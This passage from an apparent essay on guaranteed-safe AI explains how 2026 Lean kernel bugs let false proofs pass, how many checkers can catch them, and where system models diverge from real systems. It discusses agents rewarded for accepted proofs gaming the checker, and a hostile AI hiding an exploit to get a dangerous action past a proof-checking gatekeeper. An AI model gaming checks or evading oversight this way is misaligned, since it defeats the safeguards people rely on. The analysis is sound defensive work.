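The studies of AI-written specifications mostly used small problems and tested models that newer ones have surpassed. Repeating them with current models would show whether AI is improving as fast at writing faithful specifications as it is at proving. The study of buggy programs would be the most useful to repeat, with reasoning turned on and experts judging the results, because engineers most need a correct specification when the code has bugs.

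Even perfect results there wouldn't settle the question for AI safety, because every program already had a clear requirement. A better test would use a task such as dispatching ambulances in a simulated city, where people can see the outcome and say whether they accept it. Experts would write the specification with AI help. A strong AI system would then search for behaviour that meets the specification but that independent judges reject. The experts would repair each gap, and a more capable system would try again.

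If stronger systems stopped finding new gaps, the case for guaranteed safe AI would be much better than it is now. If each new system kept finding more, the sceptics would be right that proving was never the main obstacle for this kind of property. The simulation would leave out a lot that matters in a real city, so success would be weaker evidence than failure. The experiment would also need repeating in other fields, since response times and deaths are easier to measure than deception.

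## Whether the proof checker can be trusted when AI writes the proofs

A good specification doesn't help if the checker accepts an invalid proof that a program meets it. The usual reason given for trusting the checker, as de Moura told an audience in 2026, is that "you only need to trust the small kernel." Trusting the kernel worked well while people wrote the proofs, but in the summer of 2026 AI models found one way after another to make Lean's kernel accept false statements.

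### Why a small kernel seemed enough

A soundness bug is an error that lets a kernel accept a false statement. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes Mario Carneiro's project to verify a Lean kernel, explains why people had thought such bugs unlikely. Nobody had reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Carneiro had also shown that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning it cannot lead to a contradiction, if a slightly extended version of standard set theory is consistent.

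Lean 4 was a new system, and its new features changed the logic enough that Carneiro's proof no longer directly applied. The independent checkers for Lean 3 also stopped working, so people had to write new ones. According to the abstract of *Lean Meta-theory*, an Isaac Newton Institute talk on Carneiro's project, neither Lean's users nor researchers in the field understood the theory behind the system well.

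Even so, very few soundness bugs surfaced for years, partly because people rarely trigger them by accident. A mathematician's mistake is usually a step that doesn't follow, and a kernel with an obscure bug still rejects nearly all such steps. But an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept can read the kernel's source code, try inputs that no mathematician would write, and continue for as long as its budget lasts.

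A kernel bug that lets an agent prove 0 = 1 also lets it prove every other statement. For example, any number n then satisfies n = 1 × n = 0 × n = 0. If n is the number of inputs that crash a program, the agent has "proved" that the program never crashes. Using the bug takes the same effort whether the statement is easy to prove, hard to prove or false. For an easy theorem, an honest proof takes less effort than finding a bug. But if the program does crash on some input, no honest proof exists, and an agent rewarded only for accepted proofs can earn its reward only by cheating. Kernel bugs are therefore most useful to such an agent when the statement is false.

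### The Collatz "disproof"

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting the bug required a malicious metaprogram. Metaprograms are programs inside Lean code that run while Lean processes the code, and they normally write the routine parts of proofs. The bug made little practical difference because a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

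Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

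The kernel's bug concerned nested data types. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so that the type "tree" appears inside the type "list". The kernel handles nesting by generating a simpler helper type. If the outer type had a parameter that wasn't used to build its values, the helper type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could hide a nonsensical expression in the unchecked parameter.

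Nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took one component out of a structure, nanoda didn't confirm that the structure had the type the expression named. Kumar's proof put such an expression in the spot Lean's kernel never examined, so both checkers missed the error.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had become strong enough around that time to find such bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the kernel exploit worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

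### More bugs in August and September

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening." It did, partly because people went looking for more bugs. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), at least one was a soundness bug that could also get past comparator if the user didn't run nanoda as well.

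De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, this time about the bug hunt. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further routes to a contradiction that Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models:

- The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts a false equality but misses some true ones, so it can accept a = b and b = c while rejecting a = c. To save time, the kernel stored its successful tests in groups, and after the first two tests it would accept a = c as well. The result of a test therefore depended on which tests had come before, and a crafted input used this to give a data type inconsistent rules.
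- Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must stop people from extracting data from a proof. If one proof contained the number 0 and another contained 1, their equality would give 0 = 1. The kernel skipped this safeguard when it couldn't work out whether something was a statement. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory, so that it can free the memory when nobody needs the object. The counter had only 32 bits and could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the kernel go on using memory that the runtime had already freed, and build a false proof from that.

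In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) explains that the trick uses a function that cuts a slice out of a piece of text. If the slice starts at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole original. Lean's native_decide option lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which allowed Ilunga to prove that the same slice was both empty and not empty.

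This was not a kernel bug, because anyone who uses native_decide chooses to have the kernel accept the compiled code's result without checking it. GPT-5.6 found the problem during an experiment with code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the dangerous memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Do agents exploit kernel bugs unasked?

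Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

Some people expect this to change. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a charity wager. One of the bettors, Max, who has about eight years' experience with formal methods, argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on theorem proving, that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat, and that Lean will be no exception. Max adds that it is unclear whether people found all of OpenAI's reported bugs on purpose. This is a reasonable question, but Max gives no evidence that any were found by accident.

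An agent trying to pass the checker without proving the intended theorem usually has easier options than exploiting a kernel bug, such as weakening the statement. As checks on statements improve, those options will disappear and kernel bugs will become more attractive. If an exploit works even once during training, the reward will reinforce it, so developers have reason to use the strictest checkers during training as well as on the finished proof.

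### Rechecking and axiom audits

Compiling Lean code runs it, including any metaprograms it contains. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox. He explains on the Xena blog that AI-written code could in theory delete all the files on a computer. For the same reason, a kernel's verdict is weak evidence that a proof is correct if the kernel shares a process with untrusted code.

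The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data and check it in a separate program. Since October, Lean has had a command that does this inside a sandbox, and a "paranoid" version that also runs four other kernels. The paranoid version adds a copy of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas an ordinary copy might give a wrong answer without warning.

Some people suggested restricting metaprograms instead. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input even if nothing else filters it first.

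An axiom audit catches a different problem. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. Ilunga's false proof depends on a fourth, which native_decide added, so an audit would have shown something unusual. The audit didn't help with the Collatz proof. Brossard notes that it reported no axioms at all, because the kernel had accepted a nonsensical step as legitimate.

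No single precaution would have exposed every false proof of 2026.

| Fault | Where it was | What exposes a false proof that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug | official kernel | rechecking an exported proof |
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | official kernel and lean4lean | a current version of nanoda |
| Order-dependent equality | official kernel | nanoda |
| Data extracted from proofs | official kernel and nanoda | probably lean4lean |
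| Overflowing counter | Lean's runtime | a kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |
| Text slicing | compiled code | an axiom audit |

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers has a 1% chance of containing a bug that an attacker could exploit. If the bugs are independent, the chance that both checkers have one is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Lean4lean, the kernel from Carneiro's project, shows why the bugs may not be independent. Its code for inductive types, the family that includes nested types, is a port of the official kernel's code, and it had the same Collatz bug. Suppose that half of each checker's risk lies in a part that they share. Let s = 0.005 be the chance of a bug in the shared part, and q = 0.005 the chance of a bug in the rest of each checker. The chance that both checkers have a bug is now

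s + (1 − s)q² ≈ 0.00502, or about 1 in 200.

The second checker only halves the risk, whereas an independent one would cut it a hundredfold. Adding more ports of the same code would never bring the risk below s. Separately written checkers can also share mistakes, as the official kernel and nanoda did when both allowed data to be extracted from proofs.

Even fully independent checkers protect less well against an attacker than against accidents. An honest mistake gets through only if both checkers happen to miss it, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker separately and then build one proof that exploits both, as the Collatz proof did. If finding each bug takes 100 hours, finding both takes about 200, plus the work of combining them. If stronger models raise the chance of finding a bug in any given checker from 1% to 50%, there is about a 3% chance that five independent checkers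 all fail.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest where effort is most useful. A new kernel is more useful if it is built with different methods and in a different language, and removing every bug from one kernel helps more than adding several mediocre ones. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, had 36 at the start of December. Many of them will be useful for finding disagreements, but they are not all independent of one another.

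### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's basic design is part of the problem. Lean stores a complete record of each proof, called a proof object, so that other programs can check it. Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that storing proofs is unnecessary. In a design that Robin Milner introduced half a century ago, "theorem" is a protected data type. The programming language allows only the kernel's rules of inference to create a value of that type, so the system doesn't have to store the proof.

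Paulson compares proof objects to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case your main car breaks down. In the Collatz case, the proof assistant's kernel missed an error, and the independent check missed it too. Writing on 30 July, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Soon afterwards, nanoda rejected the exploits of every bug in Selsam's first batch, and both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the order-dependent equality test. The current version of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof. People found these bugs by searching for them, so nanoda has still not caught a false proof that somebody was seriously relying on. But these rejections show that a second checker can catch false proofs, which Paulson doubted.

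Proof objects also suit untrusted authors. De Moura says one of their main advantages is that the kernel can run in a separate process from the code that produced the proof. Under Milner's design, an AI system's proof code runs in the same program as the kernel, so the kernel's protection depends on the programming language's defences. Anyone who wants to repeat the check has to run that code again.

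However, the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 61.6 GB when unpacked. De Moura concedes that the current way of using external kernels won't scale to the largest libraries, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

Paulson's other complaint, that systems with proof objects tend to put too much into the kernel, has held up better. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, and several of the bugs were in the code for those rules. Isabelle instead constructs such types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. If the construction contains a mistake, the kernel rejects it, so the mistake can't make a false statement provable. Designers avoid this approach because it is laborious; Paulson compares it to breaking rocks. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have simpler kernels, to people who care most about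 soundness. His "ultimate" choice is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

AI has reduced the labour of constructing complex types from basic ones. In August, Breitner released a tool, a by-product of work with Claude, that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold. It also catches both exploits of the equality test. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the worries about the theory of nested types and blames complicated bookkeeping in the code. This diagnosis also supports Paulson's method, which keeps the bookkeeping out of the kernel.

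### Kernels that come with a proof

Breitner's tool came out of a larger plan to build a checker whose verdict people could rely on completely. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified each step in set theory. When it simplified an expression, for example, it had to prove that the old and new versions represented the same set. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

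A verified kernel avoids this overhead because a single proof, written in advance, establishes that it never accepts a false statement. Claude wrote one such kernel, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

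The proof gives everything in Lean a meaning in set theory, following Carneiro's work. Each type t stands for a set [t], and each expression e of type t stands for a member [e] of that set. A statement is a type whose members are its proofs, and a false statement such as 0 = 1 stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof e of 0 = 1, then [e] would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

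This guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- The set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.
- The official Lean kernel was right to accept con-leche's proof. This is partly circular, since bugs in that kernel were the reason for the project. But a bug would matter only if con-leche's proof happened to exploit it, and other kernels can check the same proof.
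- The formal statement of con-leche's consistency means what its readers think it means.
- The compiler, the runtime and the hardware run con-leche's algorithm correctly. The overflowing counter was a runtime fault, and a proof about the algorithm alone would not have ruled it out.

Breitner built con-ron to deal with the last of these. He had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A false proof would have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's, which de Moura considers very unlikely. But the two kernels share an algorithm and a consistency proof, so an error there would affect both.

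De Moura expects lean4lean to become the third verified kernel within months. Lean's developers are also simplifying its logic, and Breitner updates con-leche's proof to match each change. Nobody updated the old consistency proof when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3, so it stopped applying.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Con-leche was only weeks old when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland used Claude Code to check the proof at MIT and posted the results the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with their definitions.

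Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda accepted it too, in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Lean4lean accepted every compiled file, though five needed more computing steps than its default limit allows.

The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it uses a kind of data type that they didn't yet support. The successful run used a newer version of con-leche. A consistency proof doesn't guarantee that a checker can handle every valid proof, because a kernel that rejected every proof would also be consistent, just as a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy CompCert's theorem.

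The official kernel uses only one thread and was still checking the export when Sutherland posted the results. By the next day, both it and con-ron had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

Claude helped with the proof, con-leche, and Sutherland's checks, which would be worrying if the verdict depended on Claude alone. But Bailey wrote nanoda separately, and other people contributed further checkers in several programming languages. To pass, a false proof would have to exploit different faults in most of these programs at once, or an error in Lean's logic that con-leche's consistency proof had missed.

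### False theorems and false safety proofs

Mathematicians would probably have caught the Collatz "disproof" even without good checkers. A real disproof would have been a sensation, so people examined this one at once, and Gopinathan found the bug within three days. A false theorem that few people care about could go unnoticed longer. But if mathematicians build on it, they are likely to find a contradiction eventually.

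A false safety proof gives nobody a reason to look for a flaw, because the developers expected the program to be safe and the checker accepted the proof. The program runs normally until a rare input triggers the flaw or an attacker exploits it. Brossard points out that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches the specification. If a team had used Lean for such a proof, the guarantee would be in doubt until the team rechecked the proof with a corrected kernel. Brossard also compares the danger to a software supply-chain attack, in which one malicious component passes false results to every project that uses it.

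Teams that verify software can handle kernel bugs fairly well. If they keep their exported proofs, they can recheck them whenever someone finds a bug, and the bug has done no damage if the program was correct all along. According to the Lean Language Reference, Selsam's last three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people who only check their own code. A company whose agents verify its own programs falls between these two cases, and it should treat the agents as untrusted if their training rewarded them for getting proofs accepted.

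Guaranteed safe AI has less room for error. The plan assumes that the prover may be hostile and more capable than the people it serves, and a gatekeeper acts as soon as the checker accepts a proof. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug an hour after hearing of it, but they heard only because Kumar had published the exploit. A hostile AI would keep its exploit secret and use it once, perhaps to get a DNA sequence past a synthesizer. Tegmark and Omohundro also want chips to check proofs, and a flaw in a chip is much harder to fix than a flaw in Lean.

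The designers of a gatekeeper could avoid the complexity of Lean's kernel by choosing a much simpler logic, such as the one behind Candle or Metamath. AI systems could still find their proofs in Lean and then translate them. The translated proofs might be far longer and slower to check, as Breitner found when he made nanoda justify every step in set theory. That was too slow for mathematicians who want to recheck a whole library, but the delay could be acceptable for a gatekeeper that approves a few dangerous actions a day.

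## Whether the system model matches the real system

Even with a faithful specification and a sound checker, a proof about software applies to the real system only as far as its system model is accurate. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a theorem about prime numbers is about the prime numbers themselves.

An attack called rowhammer exploits a mismatch between the system model and the machine. In most system models, the contents of a memory cell change only when a program writes to that cell. In some real memory chips, an attacker can change a cell by accessing its neighbours very rapidly. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that such an attack doesn't refute a proof about the system model, because no observation of the world could. Although the proof doesn't prevent the attack, it is still useful because it lets reviewers spend less time on the verified code and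 more on the assumptions.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols after searching for more than eight months.

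Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. In one system, Verdi, the server code relied on a single operating system call to deliver a client's whole request. When the call delivered only part of it, the server crashed.

Another system, Chapar, keeps copies of data on several servers. Its proof relied on the assumption that the network delivers every message exactly once, but the system used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Repeated messages can cause errors that the proof was supposed to rule out. Suppose Ana sets a document's status to "draft" and then to "final", and Ben replies to the final version. If the network repeats Ana's first message, a third server switches the status back to "draft", and its users see Ben's reply to a version that doesn't seem to exist.

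These were research prototypes, and three systems are a small sample. But Fonseca and colleagues also examined mature unverified systems and found many protocol bugs there, so the proofs had removed a whole category of error. The remaining bugs were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, and a testing toolkit aimed at those components detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

CompCert's record is similar. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some programs. They found six such bugs in CompCert's front end, which had not been proved correct.

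They also found a gap in CompCert's system model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for an offset, so the offset can't go below −32,768. The system model left out this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the error did no harm.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the new version. Regehr, who co-wrote the 2011 study, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions and also found no errors. But GCC, an unverified compiler, failed only once in the first million and not at all in the second. By then, years of testing and repair had made it nearly as reliable as CompCert, at least on programs of this kind.

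### What seL4's proof assumed about the processor

The seL4 team also proved that the kernel can keep one program's secrets from another. This theorem "doesn't cover timing channels", according to slides from NICTA (2013), the research organisation where the team worked.

A timing channel can arise when two programs share a processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If program T fills part of the cache, it pushes out program S's data, and S runs more slowly. T can send S a 1 by filling that part and a 0 by leaving it alone, even though S can't read any of T's memory. A system model without a clock doesn't include this channel.

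In January 2018, researchers announced the Spectre attacks, which steal secrets through timing channels. Modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. Suppose a program checks that i is smaller than the length of a list before it reads item i. While the check is pending, the processor may read past the end of the list. It discards the result if the check fails, but the read has changed the cache, and an attacker can detect the change by timing later memory reads. As Murray and van Oorschot explain, someone could have proved from a reasonable system model that this program affects only the parts of the cache that hold its own data, but this was false on many real processors.

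Spectre didn't contradict seL4's theorem, since the team had excluded timing in advance. The public was less careful about the theorem's limits, and Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free".

Heiser (2018) presented "time protection" as an answer to Spectre, in which the operating system would stop programs from affecting each other's speed. The proof that seL4 does this is still unfinished. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), the proof needs processors that let the kernel either divide each shared component between programs or reset it and then wait for a fixed time. The x86 and Arm processors that the group had tested offered no way to reset some components, so the kernel could not close some timing channels. Engineers have since changed the hardware to fit the system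 model, adding the missing features to a research processor based on RISC-V.

Sison also describes a gap between the proof of the seL4 kernel and the proof of a library that runs on it. Researchers verified part of the library by assuming that the kernel's system calls behave as required. The seL4 manual describes that behaviour in English, but nobody had proved that it follows from the kernel's formal specification. Proofs for some calls are now almost complete. Until they are finished, the library's proof depends on an unproved assumption about the kernel, even though the kernel itself is verified.

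### System models written by AI

AI can now write system models quickly, which helps only if they match the code. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, created a test with eleven real systems, from simple locks to programs that keep databases in agreement. They add logging to the real code, run it and check whether the system model allows what happened. A later version of the test cuts each recording into steps of the form

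(state before, action, state after)

and checks whether the same action in the system model can lead from the first state to the second.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* (2026) gives results for 11 language models. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but on average their system models matched the code's behaviour only about 46% of the time. They did well on simple locks and badly on complex distributed systems, where they tended to reproduce textbook descriptions, such as that of the Raft protocol when modelling etcd.

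In one example, Claude Sonnet wrote a system model of ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by voting. When a server changes its vote, the real code replaces the old vote with the new one, but Claude's system model kept both. With five servers, two candidates could then each collect three votes, because one server was counted twice. In every election, the real code also lets a server that gets a message from a newer round update its own round number and then handle the message. In Claude's system model, the server could not handle such a message.

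A safety proof can succeed even though the real system is unsafe if the system model leaves out some of the system's real behaviour. If the model instead includes all of the real behaviour and some that cannot occur, the proof may fail or produce false alarms, but any proof that succeeds also applies to the real system.

Agents that can test their work do much better than the 46%. Specula is a set of tools and instructions that coding agents use to write system models and look for bugs. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) compared an agent using these tools with an ordinary coding agent on five further systems, with Claude Opus 4.8 for both. The ordinary agent's system models scored 70% for matching the code, and Specula's scored 100%.

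Specula's agents revise a system model whenever a recorded run doesn't fit it, and the models of all 48 systems they worked on needed such revisions. An agent could make any recorded run fit by loosening the model's rules, for instance by letting servers vote for anyone, so Specula also checks that the model still satisfies the protocol's main safety rules, which an overly loose model would break. The agents found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, at a median cost of $57 per system.

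A score of 100% means the system model fits the recorded runs. In one of the SIGOPS runs, the recordings didn't include one of a lock's operations, so they couldn't test that part of the system model. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula doesn't formally guarantee a match, so it can find bugs but can't show that none remain.

### What proofs about machine code still assume

Proofs about machine code, like those of the 123 libraries, avoid this problem because the theorem is about the bytes that the processor will run, so nobody has to describe the program. People still have to trust descriptions of the processor and the operating system, but Leip points out that these are one-time work. Many proofs can use the same description of x86, which gives people more chances to find errors in it, as with Mathlib's definitions. The agents' proof about xv6 exposed an error in a description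 of RISC-V this way.

A system model can be accurate enough for one theorem but not for another. Arm's processor manual leaves some results "unknown", meaning that they can differ between chips and from one moment to the next. Murray and van Oorschot examined a formal description of Arm processors that represents every unknown result by the same constant. Someone could use this description to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false of real chips. Researchers had used the description to prove that programs can't read each other's data, and the error was probably harmless for that purpose.

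seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further assumptions, such as about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm. It also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Many devices can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for one of them could undo the kernel's guarantees. Engineers must verify those drivers or leave out the devices. Even a perfect description of a chip's design doesn't cover a cosmic ray that flips a bit.

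### Cars, aircraft and world models

Engineers can also prove that a controller for a physical machine is safe, using equations of motion in place of processor instructions. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The obstacle is d metres away, and the brakes reduce the car's speed by b metres per second every second, so the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Every T seconds the controller either keeps the speed constant or starts braking until the car stops. It may keep the speed only if

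d − vT ≥ v²/(2b).

The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car always has room to stop. If the controller keeps the speed constant, the condition guarantees that the invariant still holds T seconds later. If the car brakes from v to a lower speed w, it travels (v² − w²)/(2b) metres, so at least w²/(2b) metres remain. A car that starts with enough room therefore never hits the obstacle.

On a dry road b might be 8. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with T = 0.5, the controller may keep its speed when the obstacle is 35 metres away and brake when it is 25 metres away. On a wet road b might be only 5. The car then hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 25) ≈ 12 metres per second (about 44 km/h). The equations also leave out hills, worn brakes, errors in the distance sensor and obstacles that move.

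A system model for aircraft may have to include what people do. Suppose two planes at the same height will meet in 40 seconds, and a collision-avoidance system tells one pilot to climb at 8 metres per second. If the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and the other plane stays level, the planes pass at least 280 metres apart. If the other pilot notices the danger and climbs in the same way, the planes collide, even though a proof that assumed level flight would still be valid.

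Guaranteed safe AI would need world models that cover much more than one road or two planes. Nobody has yet tested such a model in a gatekeeper for a powerful AI system, and ARIA has turned from physical systems to cybersecurity.

A capable planner also makes errors in a world model more dangerous. Suppose a world model wrongly rates one plan in 1,000 as safe and unusually effective when it is actually harmful. Someone picking at random would rarely choose one of these plans, but an AI system that compares 10,000 plans will probably find about ten of them and choose one, because they look best. This can happen even if the AI system is not deceptive. The guarantee is then weakest for the plans the system is most likely to choose.

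### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Let p be the chance that a system fails in a way its system model allows for, and m the chance that the system model is wrong in a way that matters. If we count every such error as a failure, then

P(the system fails) ≤ p + m.

A proof limits only p. The table uses invented numbers for the whole life of one system.

| Situation | p | m | Limit on the total |
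|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Proof | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1000001% |
| Proof with a limit 1,000 times lower | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1000000001% |
| Original proof, better system model | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0100001% |

The original proof lowers the limit by a factor of 11, which is a good reason to verify software that has no proof yet. Improving the proof further barely lowers it, but making the system model ten times more reliable lowers it by a factor of almost 10.

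Some errors in a system model do no harm, like CompCert's oversized offset. If only one in 100 caused a failure, model errors would add a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is still 10,000 times the risk the proof leaves. The comparison changes if the proof's limit on risk applies to each action instead of the system's whole life. If a gatekeeper approved a million actions, each with a one-in-a-billion risk, the total risk would be about 0.1%, as large as m, and a stronger proof would be worth having.

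An error rate of one in 1,000 may also be optimistic. Two of the three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had shim layers that broke the assumptions of their proofs. People would have caught some of these errors before relying on the systems, but nothing in this record suggests a rate that low.

Easier proofs can reduce m indirectly, though, because they make it practical to use more detailed system models. When people had to write every line of a proof, the length of machine-code proofs was a strong reason to verify only the C code and trust the compiler. AI systems can also redo a proof each time someone corrects the system model. Easier proofs help most when people know what detail to add, as they do for compilers and processors, and least when nobody can write down the right equations.

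### Ways to reduce model error

A cautious system model replaces an uncertain quantity with its worst plausible value. For the car, engineers could assume ice, with b = 1. At 72 km/h the controller would then need 10 + 200 = 210 metres of clear road to keep its speed, instead of 35. The proof would cover dry, wet and icy roads, but the car would be nearly useless in a city. Caution works best when the worst case isn't much worse than the usual one, and it protects only against errors in quantities that somebody thought to include.

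Another remedy is to check the assumptions while the system runs. The car could estimate the road's grip from the slip of its wheels and slow down when the grip falls. The warning has to come while a safe response is still possible, which is too late for a car travelling at 72 km/h that discovers ice 35 metres from an obstacle. A monitor that gave enough warning of 99% of model errors would still cut the table's m from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. But engineers can monitor only the assumptions they know about, and some are hard to measure. For example, a gatekeeper would struggle to check whether an AI system's message had affected a reader as the world model predicted.

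Engineers can also restrict the system to surroundings that fit the system model. They can run seL4 without devices that write directly to memory, or keep a robot inside a fenced cell with a dry, level floor. The DNA synthesizer that accepts only signed sequences is another example, since its proof is about electronics instead of biology. Murray and van Oorschot warn that such restrictions are a drawback of verification, and that a proof stops applying if users later break them. An owner who adds a network card or opens the fence may not realise that the guarantee no longer holds.

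These remedies work well for infrastructure and industrial machines but are poorly suited to a general-purpose AI assistant, because people want it to do many different tasks and it affects the world mostly through what they do with its answers.

### Measuring how often system models are wrong

People can measure m, although nobody can prove that it is small. Developers of verified systems could publish every assumption before release, and independent investigators could then record which failures came from a broken assumption or from something missing in the system model. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one system model in 1,000 has a relevant error, investigators would need about 3,000 comparable cases without such an error, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. This is feasible for small programs that run on the same processors, but not for power grids or national economies, which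 are few and differ from one another.

A faster test would follow the ambulance experiment but use a system model instead of a specification. One team would model a real machine, such as a warehouse robot, and agents would then try to make the machine do something the model rules out. Recordings of normal use, like those in SysMoBench, rarely include such behavior. If stronger agents kept succeeding with one robot in one building, a world model of a city would have little chance of matching the real city. If they stopped succeeding, researchers could move on to machines that share their space with people, where the equations are least certain.

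## What can be proved about AI models and the software around them

An AI model is also a program. It multiplies numbers, adds them and applies a few fixed functions, so in principle an AI prover could establish facts about it, as it can about a compression library. But the model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose, so the prover has no programmer's reasoning to follow. The three views differ most over whether making proofs easy to produce can overcome this problem.

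Tests can miss serious flaws in AI models. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes Go programs that play better than any person but fail to notice when a ring-shaped group of their stones is about to be captured. A strong amateur learned to exploit this and beat them. A proof that such a program never loses a group this way would have to cover every position, however unusual.

### Passing a range of inputs through a network

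Most work on neural-network verification tries to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Suppose a network sorts images into classes, and f_j(x) is its score for class j on image x. If it puts the image x₀ in class c, robustness means that

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j and every image x whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

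Researchers often choose ε = 1/255, which lets each colour value change by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Tests can cover only some of the resulting images, so a verifier passes the whole range through the network at once.

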